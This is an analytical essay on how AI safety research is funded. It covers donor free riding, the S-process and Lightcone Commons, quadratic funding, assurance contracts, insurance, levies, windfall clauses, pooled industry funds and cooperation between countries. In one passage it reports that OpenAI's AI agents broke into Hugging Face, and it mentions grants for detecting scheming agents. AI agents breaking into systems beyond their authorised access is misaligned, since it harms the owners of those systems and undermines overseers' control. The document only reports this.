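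Uncertainty about the large funder's plans can leave the team unfunded. If there is a 60% chance that the large funder will top up the team, a dollar given to the team does 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 units of good on average. That is less than 2, so the small donor doesn't give to the team. There is then a 40% chance that the team gets nothing from either of them, although it was the small donor's first choice. Several small donors could all make this calculation about the same team.

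A large funder can leave room for others by refusing to pay more than a set share of any project's budget, such as half. Small donors then know that their gifts will add something. But if they don't give, the large funder has to choose between leaving a good project short of money and breaking its rule. Once donors have seen it break the rule, they can go back to waiting.

One advantage of having a dominant funder is speed. Resolution says that Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant only six weeks after their first conversation. Ten equal donors would have had to agree on who should pay what, and each would have had a reason to hold out. Resolution's funding is an example of Olson's privileged group, in which one member gains enough to pay the whole bill. Resolution intends to raise money from a mix of donors later, once it has results to show. This is reasonable, but it means that Coefficient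 Giving bears the risk of failure while later donors can wait to see whether the research works.

### The S-process

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund combines the opinions of several advisers, whom it calls recommenders, using a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". A round in the second half of 2023 had six recommenders and two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

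For each application, a recommender writes a marginal value function, showing how useful the next dollar would be at every level of funding. A small team might make excellent use of its first $200,000 and fairly poor use of anything more. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, each time assigning a little money to the project that recommender now considers most valuable, given what the project has already received. The funders can run the calculation many times to see how the results would change if they gave some recommenders more money to allocate than others.

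For example, two recommenders might each have $200,000 to assign in steps of $100,000. Both like project X, which needs $200,000. The first recommender's second choice is Y, and the other's is Z.

1. The first recommender's turn comes, and $100,000 goes to X.
2. The second recommender also puts X first, so another $100,000 goes to X.
3. X now has enough, so the first recommender's remaining $100,000 goes to Y.
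4. The second recommender's remaining $100,000 goes to Z.

The two recommenders have split the cost of X without negotiating, and neither gained by waiting for the other. However, the method does not check whether their value functions are honest. If the second recommender had given X a low score, the first would have paid for all of it, Z would have received $200,000, and Y would have received nothing.

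Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender, thinks people rarely do this. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he says the fund has been unusually good at getting participants to agree not to game the system and at shutting out those who try. That is easier with half a dozen people who expect to work together again than with a large group of strangers.

### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

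Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the LessWrong forum, built Lightcone Commons to open a similar process to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. It had earlier helped develop the software for the S-process. That software and a related programme had already helped donors distribute more than $100 million.

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a funding platform where every donor and evaluator submits a funding order, a list of projects in the order they would fund them until their money ran out. Donors can also include evaluators in their funding order and let them choose the projects. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. No donor can veto a grant that another donor wants to make.

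When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the amount that both are willing to fund in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the more willing donor pays the remaining $50,000.

Suppose one donor is giving $30 million in a round, another is giving $10 million, and both want a $4 million project to be fully funded. Each contributes a tenth of its budget for the round, so the first pays $3 million and the second pays $1 million. This seems fair, and neither has to worry about being the only one to pay.

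The smaller donor can still do better by hiding its interest. The table shows four things it could do, assuming the larger donor is honest in each case.

| What the smaller donor does | Larger donor pays | Smaller donor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shows its full interest | $3 million | $1 million |
| Brings only $5 million into the round and gives the rest elsewhere | $3.43 million | $0.57 million |
| Says it would fund the project only up to $2 million | $3.5 million | $0.5 million |
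| Leaves the project off its list | $4 million | Nothing |

If the smaller donor leaves the project off its list, the project still gets its $4 million and the donor saves $1 million for its own favourites. The larger donor has more to gain from hiding its interest, since it would save $3 million if the smaller donor then paid the whole bill. But that would use up 40% of the smaller donor's budget, and the smaller donor might refuse. If both donors hide their interest, the project gets nothing, just as in the waiting game.

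Lightcone Commons describes its rule as "not a perfect algorithm" and aims only for one that is good enough. Some of its other rules make cheating harder. When a donor changes its budget or list, the others can respond, and the round ends only when everyone has approved the result. Donors who then fail to send their money within two months can never take part again. If donors keep reacting to one another without settling, Habryka can arrange a compromise or remove someone from the round.

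These rules deal with broken promises much better than with hidden preferences. A donor who leaves out a project may honestly think it is a poor one, and nobody can prove otherwise. Delegation probably helps more with hidden preferences, because a donor who relies on an evaluator's list can't easily drop the popular projects from it, and other participants can normally see that list. The platform also plans a round every three months, so people who always seem to lose interest in popular projects may get a reputation for it.

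### The first round

Shortly after the launch in the summer of 2026, Lightcone Commons expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round. This was its provisional list of funders.

| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5 million together |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
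| ARM Fund, which also focuses on AI | about $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | about $0.3 million together |

The list comes to about $24 million, and Tallinn and Moskovitz account for more than 60% of it. Tallinn would give his $10 million only if the others gave at least $10 million between them, which gave them a strong reason to take part. Moskovitz's money was especially important because without it, the other donors' gifts came to only about $9.3 million, just short of the threshold.

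Lightcone Commons has since decided on the first round's grants. The total distributed can't show whether the platform reduced free riding, because Tallinn and Moskovitz were already giving large amounts elsewhere and the Long-Term Future Fund would have spent its $2 million anyway. A better test would be whether projects that several donors like now get money sooner, or donors who used to stay away have started to contribute.

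The round also had conflicts of interest. The evaluators included Habryka and Caleb Parikh, who heads the Long-Term Future Fund and runs the ARM Fund. Lightcone waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution to avoid appearing to profit from it. The waiver removes the financial motive, but evaluators may still favour people they know, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

### Repaying the donor who goes first

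Lightcone Commons also addresses waiting more directly, by letting a donor give a trusted person, called a direct grantor, a budget to spend immediately. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project wins money in the next round, the first $10,000 of that money goes back to the grantor's budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar system, called speculation grants.

Outside any platform, a small funder with $1 million a year might give a new project $50,000. If Coefficient Giving later grants the project $500,000, it could let the project use $50,000 of that to repay the small funder. Normally the small funder would avoid a project that Coefficient Giving was likely to support. With repayment, that likelihood becomes a reason to fund the project first, because the small funder can expect to get its money back and the project can start months earlier.

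The weakness is that early donors have an incentive to guess what the large funder wants. A small funder gets its money back if it backs a project that Coefficient Giving likes, but not if it backs an unusual idea that Coefficient Giving later rejects. Lightcone Commons encourages donors to repay part of the money for projects that narrowly failed to win over the main donors. This makes some unusual choices less costly, but it doesn't help with projects that the main donors clearly reject.

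### A few donors choose the research

The field has depended on a few donors from the start. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field to a small group of private donors around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They connect its culture to transhumanism, which welcomes the prospect of technology changing human nature, and later to effective altruism. They report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and note that most people at the two institutes had no background in technical AI research.

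A drawback of relying on a privileged group is that the donor who pays for a public good also decides what kind of good it will be. If a few donors prefer theoretical research to political campaigning, the field will produce a lot of theory, even if campaigning would do more good. One critic counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate among the people who make AI safety grants, and argued that this imbalance leads them to favour research.

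Lightcone Commons may spread decisions more widely, because its evaluators disagree about many things and donors can add their own evaluators. But two of the seven evaluators it named at launch, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has concluded that alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time. Donors who follow these two evaluators' advice may fund less safety research.

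Weiss-Blatt and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, make the more serious charge that these donors manufacture concern about AI by paying the organisations that express it. Grant records show that a few donors support many of the best-known organisations, but the concern came before most of the money. According to Campos and Schiff, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began working on the dangers of AI in 2005, when its founders decided that the technology they had wanted to speed up might kill people. Large grants came more than a decade later. Donors seem to have amplified a belief that already existed, as donors to most causes do.

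The critics' point does matter for how outsiders should weigh the evidence. If one donor funded five organisations because they already took a danger seriously, their shared warning is much weaker evidence than five separate judgments would be. The warnings may still be right, but it makes sense to look at each organisation's evidence instead of counting organisations.

Funders say that the shortage of people to make and receive grants is a bigger problem than their own preferences. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that the foundation had made too few such grants for a year or two. He blamed a lack of staff, which he said was partly due to the difficulty of hiring people with the right technical knowledge. He also said that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were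 ready to start. 80,000 Hours also thinks there are too few grantmakers.

These explanations are plausible but not entirely reassuring, because what counts as an excellent project depends on who is judging, and people who expect to be turned down may never apply. More grantmakers with different views would help with both the shortage and the lack of diversity.

Coefficient Giving has also become less dependent on one family. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that other donors provided more than $100 million in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025, which would be about a fifth of that year's total. But Coefficient Giving still advises these donors, so the sources of money have diversified more than the people who decide where it goes.

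### Money that depends on AI companies

AI safety research lost a large donor in 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a charitable fund in February, and by August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX went bankrupt in November, and many organisations had to return money they had received in the few months before the bankruptcy.

Much of the field's future funding depends on the value of AI companies. Alexander Berger told the news site Semafor in September 2026 that wealth from AI could add about $40 billion a year to American giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that this would equal the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

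The $40 billion would go to every kind of cause, including universities, hospitals and churches. A 1% share would give AI safety $400 million a year, several times its total in 2023. A 12% share, which is what Open Philanthropy used to give it, would come to $4.8 billion, more than the field could easily spend well. The lower figure seems more plausible because new donors may have no particular interest in AI safety.

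Anthropic went public on 19 November. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering ever. The listing makes Berger's projection more likely to come true, but it met only one of Berger's two conditions, because OpenAI had not yet listed. None of the $81 billion is a donation, and charities benefit only when shareholders give them shares or sell shares and donate the proceeds. After most listings, founders and staff must wait before selling, often for about six months.

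Some people in the field were already worried about spending the money badly. Four days after the listing, Young (2026) wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the mood reminded him of 2022, when the FTX fund let many people hand out its money with few checks. He asked what mistakes donors had made then, apart from the fraud at FTX.

Others worried that donors might lose much of the money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft cited an AI system's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. A donor with $10 billion, nine-tenths of it in AI shares, would have $2.8 billion left after such a fall. Because several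 donors would lose money at once, having more than one wouldn't be enough to protect an organisation. Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in such a world. As with saving money for later, that depends on why the shares fell.

Dependence on AI shares also creates a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and Redwood was one of two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan observes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value. If an investigation took 1% off Anthropic's initial valuation, Anthropic's shareholders would lose $15 billion, more than three times what Coefficient Giving had directed to all causes by late 2025. Donors who held those shares would then have less to give the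 investigators, who would know this when they wrote their report.

So far these ties haven't kept everyone quiet. The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement criticising the risks the company was taking, and more than 1,000 people signed it. The centre had received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Everyone can see a public statement, but outsiders would probably never know if an investigator softened a finding or a donor didn't renew a grant.

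Existing donors are already changing what they do because they expect new money. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its planned support for GiveWell's recommendations that year from $175 million to $1 billion. It called this a one-off surge and said the main reason was growing expectations of future giving by Good Ventures and others. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) asks whether there will be enough good plans to fund when the new money arrives.

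In AI safety, the same expectation could lead donors to wait for one another on a much larger scale. Someone with $50 million might reasonably leave a safety project to Anthropic's newly rich shareholders and spend the money on something those shareholders are unlikely to support. The shareholders might see that Coefficient Giving already pays for organisations like Resolution and decide that AI safety has enough money. Each side would then be relying on the other to pay, and if AI shares fell before anyone sold them, perhaps neither would.

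## Ways to share the cost of safety research

Economists have designed several rules that give companies and donors more reason to pay for research they all use. In AI safety, most of these rules have only been proposed. The main exception is the pooled fund, in which several contributors finance a single grant programme.

### Quadratic funding

Under quadratic funding, companies or donors contribute to the projects they like, and a government or large donor tops up each project. The top-up is bigger when more of them contribute. If c₁ to cₙ are the contributions, the project receives:

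**total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²**

If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (√1 + √1 + √1 + √1)² = 16 million dollars, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives (√4)² = 4 million dollars, and the government adds nothing.

The top-up makes up for the benefits to others that each contributor would otherwise ignore. The ten funders who each gain 2√G million dollars from research would do best to spend $100 million together, but at that level a funder who spends one more dollar gets back only 10 cents. When the ten contribute equally under quadratic funding, a funder who gives one more dollar raises the total by $10 and so gets back the whole dollar. Each therefore gives $1 million, and the government adds $90 million to bring the total to $100 million.

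This assumes that the ten funders don't pay for the top-up themselves. If the government taxes them equally to raise it, and they realise that bigger gifts mean a bigger tax, they will give less and the total will be only about $28 million. That is still far more than the $1 million they would spend without the scheme. The formula also sets no limit on what the government might owe, which is a problem if its budget is fixed.

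*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes quadratic funding for the safety research that developers need. Developers and research institutions would suggest projects, developers would contribute to the ones they wanted, and the government would top up their contributions using compulsory fees on training large models. Fees would be higher for riskier training, so developers would want research that lowered them. Without the fees, developers would fund only as much research as suited them, because quadratic funding counts what a project is worth to its contributors and leaves out the benefit to everyone else.

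Contributors can exploit the formula by colluding. Suppose each of four developers has a favourite project that is useless to the other three. If each gives $4 million to its own project, every project gets $4 million and the public pays nothing. But if they agree that each will give $1 million to every project, each developer still spends $4 million, every project gets $16 million, and the public pays $48 million in total. One developer acting alone could also get $16 million for its project by splitting its $4 million equally among four organisations that it secretly controls and having each contribute.

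Trout says the scheme would need defences against both fake contributors and collusion. For another part of the plan, Trout suggests heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers, which could work here too. Fake contributors should be fairly easy to catch when only a few large companies take part. Collusion is harder to prove, because four companies that support the same project may all find it useful, and the formula is meant to reward such shared support. The plan is still a proposal, and Trout acknowledges that quadratic funding needs more testing.

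### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a promise to pay only if enough other people make the same promise. If the pledges fall short of the target, contributors get back any money they have already paid, so they don't risk paying for a project that fails because too few others contributed.

Suppose again that a safety technique costs $30 million and would save each of five developers $10 million. An organiser asks each developer for $6 million and goes ahead only if all five sign. No developer can let the others pay for it, because one refusal cancels the project.

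With a plain refund, a developer that expects someone else to refuse has no particular reason to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that, if the target is missed, the organiser should also pay a bonus to everyone who signed. The table shows what one developer gains with a bonus of $0.5 million.

| Gain in millions of dollars | The other four all sign | At least one other refuses |
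|---|---|---|
| Signs, with a plain refund | 4 | 0 |
| Signs, with a refund and bonus | 4 | 0.5 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, signing is better whatever the others do. All five should therefore sign, and the organiser never has to pay the bonus.

The contract works only if developers believe it will be cancelled when any of them refuses to sign. If four developers sign and the fifth refuses, the four could still buy the technique for $7.5 million each and gain $2.5 million each. A developer that expects them to do this will refuse, because it would then gain $10 million instead of $4 million. The organiser also has to know roughly what the research is worth to each developer. If one of them would save only $5 million, it won't pay $6 million, and the project will be cancelled. If the contract offers a bonus, the organiser would then owe the other four a total of $2 million.

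AI safety donors have used a simpler version. Jaan Tallinn's conditional offer to Lightcone Commons had no bonus. It depended on the total that other donors gave and did not require any particular donor to contribute, so each could still hope that others would make up the amount.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability gives a developer a reason to make its own models safe, but not to share what it learns. A developer isn't liable for accidents at other companies, so telling them how a safeguard works doesn't reduce its own legal costs. It may also lose customers if its rivals' models become as safe as its own.

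An insurer that covers several developers has more reason to pay for research that helps them all. If one insurer pays all the accident costs of the five developers, a technique that costs $30 million saves it $50 million in claims. If each developer had a different insurer, each insurer would save only $10 million, and the insurers would have the same free-rider problem as the developers.

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) collects cases from other industries. Some insurers have funded safety research, spread good practice and lobbied for stricter rules. Others have charged too little to win customers, or helped clients avoid liability by hiding information. Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company has less reason to be careful when someone else pays for its accidents. Trout judges insurance by whether the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents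 outweigh this effect. He thinks they are most likely to do so for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to discourage those.

For the largest AI developers, Trout favours a law that requires insurance only against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally one owned by its customers (a mutual), would cover all of these developers. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else.

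A mutual has an advantage over an outside insurer when insurance covers only part of the cost of an accident, which is a common way to keep customers careful. If an outside insurer pays half of each developer's losses, the $30 million technique saves the insurer $25 million and the developers another $25 million, so the insurer won't fund the research. In a mutual, the developers own the insurer, so they get the full $50 million in savings and have a reason to vote for the research.

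Such an insurer would still have limited reason to prevent the worst disasters because, like a developer, it can't lose more than it has. It might also share research only with its members, which would make the research a club good. Trout doesn't expect an insurer like this to appear unless governments require one. He works for a company that insures AI. The company did not pay for the study, but it would probably benefit from a larger insurance market.

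### Levies and windfall clauses

The compulsory fees in Trout's 2024 plan are a levy that developers would pay before each large training run. Paying in advance matters for risks such as extinction, since nobody could collect damages afterwards. The plan has two steps:

1. The government surveys experts, including the developers, about how likely various disasters are at different levels of training.
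2. It charges each run according to those estimates and the amount of computing used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would therefore survey mostly independent people, and might leave out a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, so that understating the risk would lower only its rivals' fees. The survey would also pay people whose answers were more common than the group had predicted, a method meant to make honesty the best strategy. But honest answers can still be wrong, and nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes.

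The alternative is a cruder fee that is easier to calculate. American nuclear plants used to pay for government cover at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. Trout points out that this gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully once it was built. A levy on revenue would have the same weakness, but it could raise a lot of money. A 0.1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would have raised about $18 million.

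A windfall clause would raise money much later. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner must give much of the prize to causes the loser also values, losing matters less, so companies have less reason to cut precautions.

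Suppose two companies know that one is ahead by 0.3. Suppose also that each considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster and values a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps. In the table, a payoff of 1 means winning everything safely.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Other company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
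| 80% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Both companies gain from the larger pledge because the prize probably won't survive without it, and a smaller share of a surviving prize is worth more than keeping all of one that is likely to be lost. Bova and colleagues find that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and most often when the race is most dangerous. They suggest an assurance contract, under which the clause applies only if every competitor signs. This gives each company a reason to join, but it also lets any one company block the arrangement.

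The promise is difficult to enforce. A company that wins such a race might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues show that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead, but their result applies to companies that are still racing. Once a company has won, it would keep more money by breaking its promise. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit. It dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025.

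The windfall clause is also a poor way to fund safety research directly. The money arrives only after someone has built extremely profitable AI without causing a disaster, by which time the most urgent research should already be finished.

### Public grants and control of the money

Taxes fund public grants, so nobody in the country can refuse to contribute. Governments can also fund work with no commercial value. But a grant programme usually has to compete for money in each budget, unlike a levy with its own legal basis.

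| | Who pays | How certain the money is | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Developers, as they train models | Fairly certain once it is law, until a government repeals it | Whoever the law names |
| Windfall clause | The winner of the race | Very uncertain, and late | Whoever the clause names |
| Public grants | Taxpayers | Fairly certain for the current budget | Officials and expert reviewers |

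Giving developers more control can make them more willing to pay. Under Trout's plan, the government would set the agenda by choosing the survey questions, and developers would choose projects by contributing to them. In the windfall model, companies take more precautions if they like the causes that will receive donations. But a developer will prefer projects that help its own models, and a fund that developers control may neglect research on whether they should build such models.

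### The pooled funds so far

Three pooled funds have brought companies together with governments or donors.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Multi-agent safety call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2023 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Size | Over $10 million | Over £27 million | Up to $10 million |
| Company contributors | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, with support from Google's charity, Google.org |
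| Other contributors | Four philanthropic partners, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences | Agencies in the UK, Canada and Australia, Schmidt Sciences and others | Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and ARIA, a UK government research agency |
| Status | No open call; remaining money for narrow projects | Closed; no similar round likely in 2026 | Awards due in autumn 2026 |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the four companies in the first column, set up the AI Safety Fund. The fund's launch announcement, reproduced in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), described its $10 million as "initial funding". Almost three years after the launch, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed the total as "$10 million+". Even if the four companies had provided all $10 million, they would have paid an average of $2.5 million each, about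 as much revenue as Anthropic earned every half-hour in the second quarter of 2026.

The AI Safety Fund's first grants went to researchers it had invited to develop new ways of testing models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the researchers could study only models that companies had already deployed, and the results had to be public. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes one product of the fund, a test of whether AI could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Such a test is a public good that every developer can use.

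The second round, which was open to applicants, closed in January 2025 with more than 100 proposals. In June, the fund's independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was shutting down. The Frontier Model Forum took over, and in December its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million. Their projects included methods for detecting scheming AI agents and biological threats.

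The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has been larger and less tied to current products. Its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. In February 2026 AISI reported that it had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. One grant went to economists who study how rules and incentives could help people control AI.

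Funders that pooled their money could still score applications by their own criteria and set their own terms, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The Canadian government's contribution of up to $1 million through the research organisation CIFAR, for example, was only for research in Canada. Researchers were normally paid monthly, after doing the work, which is easier for a university than for a small independent team.

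The third pool, which Google DeepMind announced in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, funds research on how AI agents from different organisations behave when many of them interact. For example, researchers might build a simulated market to see whether trading agents cause sudden crashes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* caps grants at $300,000 for exploratory work and $1 million for more ambitious projects. It allows companies to take part in projects but not to lead them. It also requires applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, which is a sensible way to avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway.

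### Do the pools add money?

Members of a pooled fund are still tempted to free ride, because each decides how much to put in. But the fund saves researchers from applying to every funder separately, and it can let contributors see that others are paying too.

The Alignment Project provides the best evidence that joint funding can increase the total money available. It started with just over £15 million, and new partners and others added £12 million, so the first contributors don't seem to have cut their support when others joined. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's £5.6 million allowed the project to fund more proposals that reviewers had already approved. At the average grant of £450,000, that amount would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. However, OpenAI might have spent the money on other safety research if it had not joined.

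Some contributions cost the contributor less than their stated value. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered the project up to £5 million in credits for its cloud computing service. If AWS has spare computers, the credits cost it much less than that, although they are still useful to researchers who would otherwise have to buy them. The project also offered venture capital for companies with commercial alignment products. Investors hope to earn that money back, unlike funders who give grants for research that nobody can sell.

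The multi-agent call looks more like a new label for existing plans. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says the call also advances programmes that Schmidt Sciences and ARIA already run. Those two might have spent their shares on similar research without the call. The announcement doesn't say how much each funder will pay, so it's hard to judge how much is new. A better test would compare each contributor's total spending on outside safety research before and after it joined.

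The funding also has to last. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute expected to take applications for another round of the Alignment Project that summer. By August, it said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had counted on a second round would have to find other funding.

At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, the three pools total about $56 million, roughly a third of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving alone could give Resolution. Companies can provide much more when they want to. *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. That is more than seven times the size of the Alignment Project,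 though "resources" may include computing power and access to models as well as cash.

### Company influence on the research

Companies can influence a pooled fund without choosing individual grants. The AI Safety Fund's early rule that researchers study deployed models favoured tests that member companies could use on their products. It also excluded theoretical work on systems that don't exist yet, which companies have less commercial reason to fund. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) said it would draw on the member companies' technical expertise. Since the institute closed, an industry body has managed the remaining money directly.

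The agenda for the multi-agent call came partly from three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. People who have studied a problem are well placed to suggest what to work on next, but a researcher who thinks the questions in all three papers are the wrong ones will find it harder to get a grant.

OpenAI says its grant to the Alignment Project does not influence how the project selects research. This is fairly believable, because the project had already reviewed many proposals by the time of the grant. OpenAI also argues that independent researchers should explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, in case today's main methods fail. The project's choice of subjects is consistent with that aim.

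The project still has connections to the companies. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who advises it on what to study, also sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK AI Security Institute lists a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind as another adviser. The other five advisers work at universities or nonprofits, so neither company has much power to set the agenda through the advisers. The institute also has priority access to leading AI models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that own them.

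A company usually keeps more control when it makes grants alone. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for adapting AI models. The company suggested topics related to models with public weights, which it had recently started releasing, but also invited other ideas. The research could help everyone who uses such models, but the credits are useful only to researchers willing to use Tinker. A pool that pays cash lets researchers choose their own tools, including a competitor's.

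## Cooperation between governments on safety research

A country that pays for AI safety research can't charge the other countries that benefit. If British researchers publish a reliable way to tell when a model is lying, developers in Portugal can use it for free, and the Portuguese government has little reason to help pay for the next discovery. Its contribution would barely change the amount of research, and most of the benefit would go to people in other countries.

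The United States and China can each afford a large research programme, but they have another reason to hold back, because each fears that shared results will help the other. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government hesitates to spend on safety because its rival might spend the same resources on offensive AI. Suppose that sharing an American safety method would make a disaster in a Chinese laboratory less likely, a benefit worth $5 billion to Americans. If sharing it would also help China build stronger models, and American officials count that as an $8 billion loss, they will keep the method secret even if sharing it would be worth $50 billion to everyone else.

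The leading country sometimes gains from sharing safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, this was possible because both sides clearly benefited from avoiding an accidental war and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Many AI safety methods would also clearly benefit both sides, but they are not simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information.

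### Could one superpower pay alone?

The United States probably has enough at stake to fund a large programme by itself. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious method, the expected value of the American lives saved would equal $10 billion of spending on AI safety if that spending lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. China has more than four times as many people, so it would break even at about the same reduction in risk if it valued each life at a quarter as much. Either country could therefore be the kind of large beneficiary that Olson thought would provide a public good alone.

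Governments would still provide too little safety research. Suppose research has the same diminishing returns as in the example of the ten funders, and that the world would do best to spend $16 billion. Suppose also that the United States receives 25% of the benefit, China 20%, and ten middle powers 3% each. Middle powers are countries such as Canada and Japan, which have strong researchers but much smaller AI industries than the two leaders. The table shows how much each country would spend if no other country paid.

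| Who decides | Share of the benefit | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| One middle power | 3% | $14 million |
| China | 20% | $640 million |
| United States | 25% | $1 billion |
| Ten middle powers together | 30% | $1.44 billion |
| United States and China together | 45% | $3.24 billion |
| Every country together | 100% | $16 billion |

The shares are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. With these returns, spending rises with the square of a country's share of the benefit, so a country that gets a quarter of the benefit funds a sixteenth of the ideal amount. If the two superpowers decided together, they would spend more than three times the American figure.

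Each government also has a reason to wait for the other to spend. If the United States spends $1 billion, China gains nothing by adding to it. But if American officials could convince China that the United States would spend nothing, China would spend $640 million, and Americans would be better off than if they had paid the $1 billion.

Some safety research is impossible for one country to do alone, however much it spends. An agreement to limit AI would need a way to verify compliance, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a monitoring device that only Americans had designed and tested. Bucknall and colleagues think that developing verification methods jointly would make both sides more likely to trust and use them. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. Testing models in dozens of languages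 requires people who know those languages and cultures. Safety discoveries made in the United States also don't protect anyone from a foreign developer that ignores them.

### What different statements call the public good

By 2025, scientists, officials and a UN body had all connected AI with public goods, but they had different goods in mind. Each good implies different duties and different people to pay for it.

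| Statement | The public good | Who would have to act | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement, September 2024 | Safety of advanced AI | Developers, who must show that their systems are safe, and states, which must check | States, donors and companies |
| Manhattan Declaration, September 2024 | Scientific understanding of AI | Researchers, who share results and include more countries | Mainly the funders of science |
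| UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, September 2024 | Knowledge, standards and the capacity to govern AI | Countries with expertise, which help others to build it | Contributors to a global fund |
| Chinese government, since 2025 | AI technology itself | Countries and companies that have the technology | The same countries and companies |

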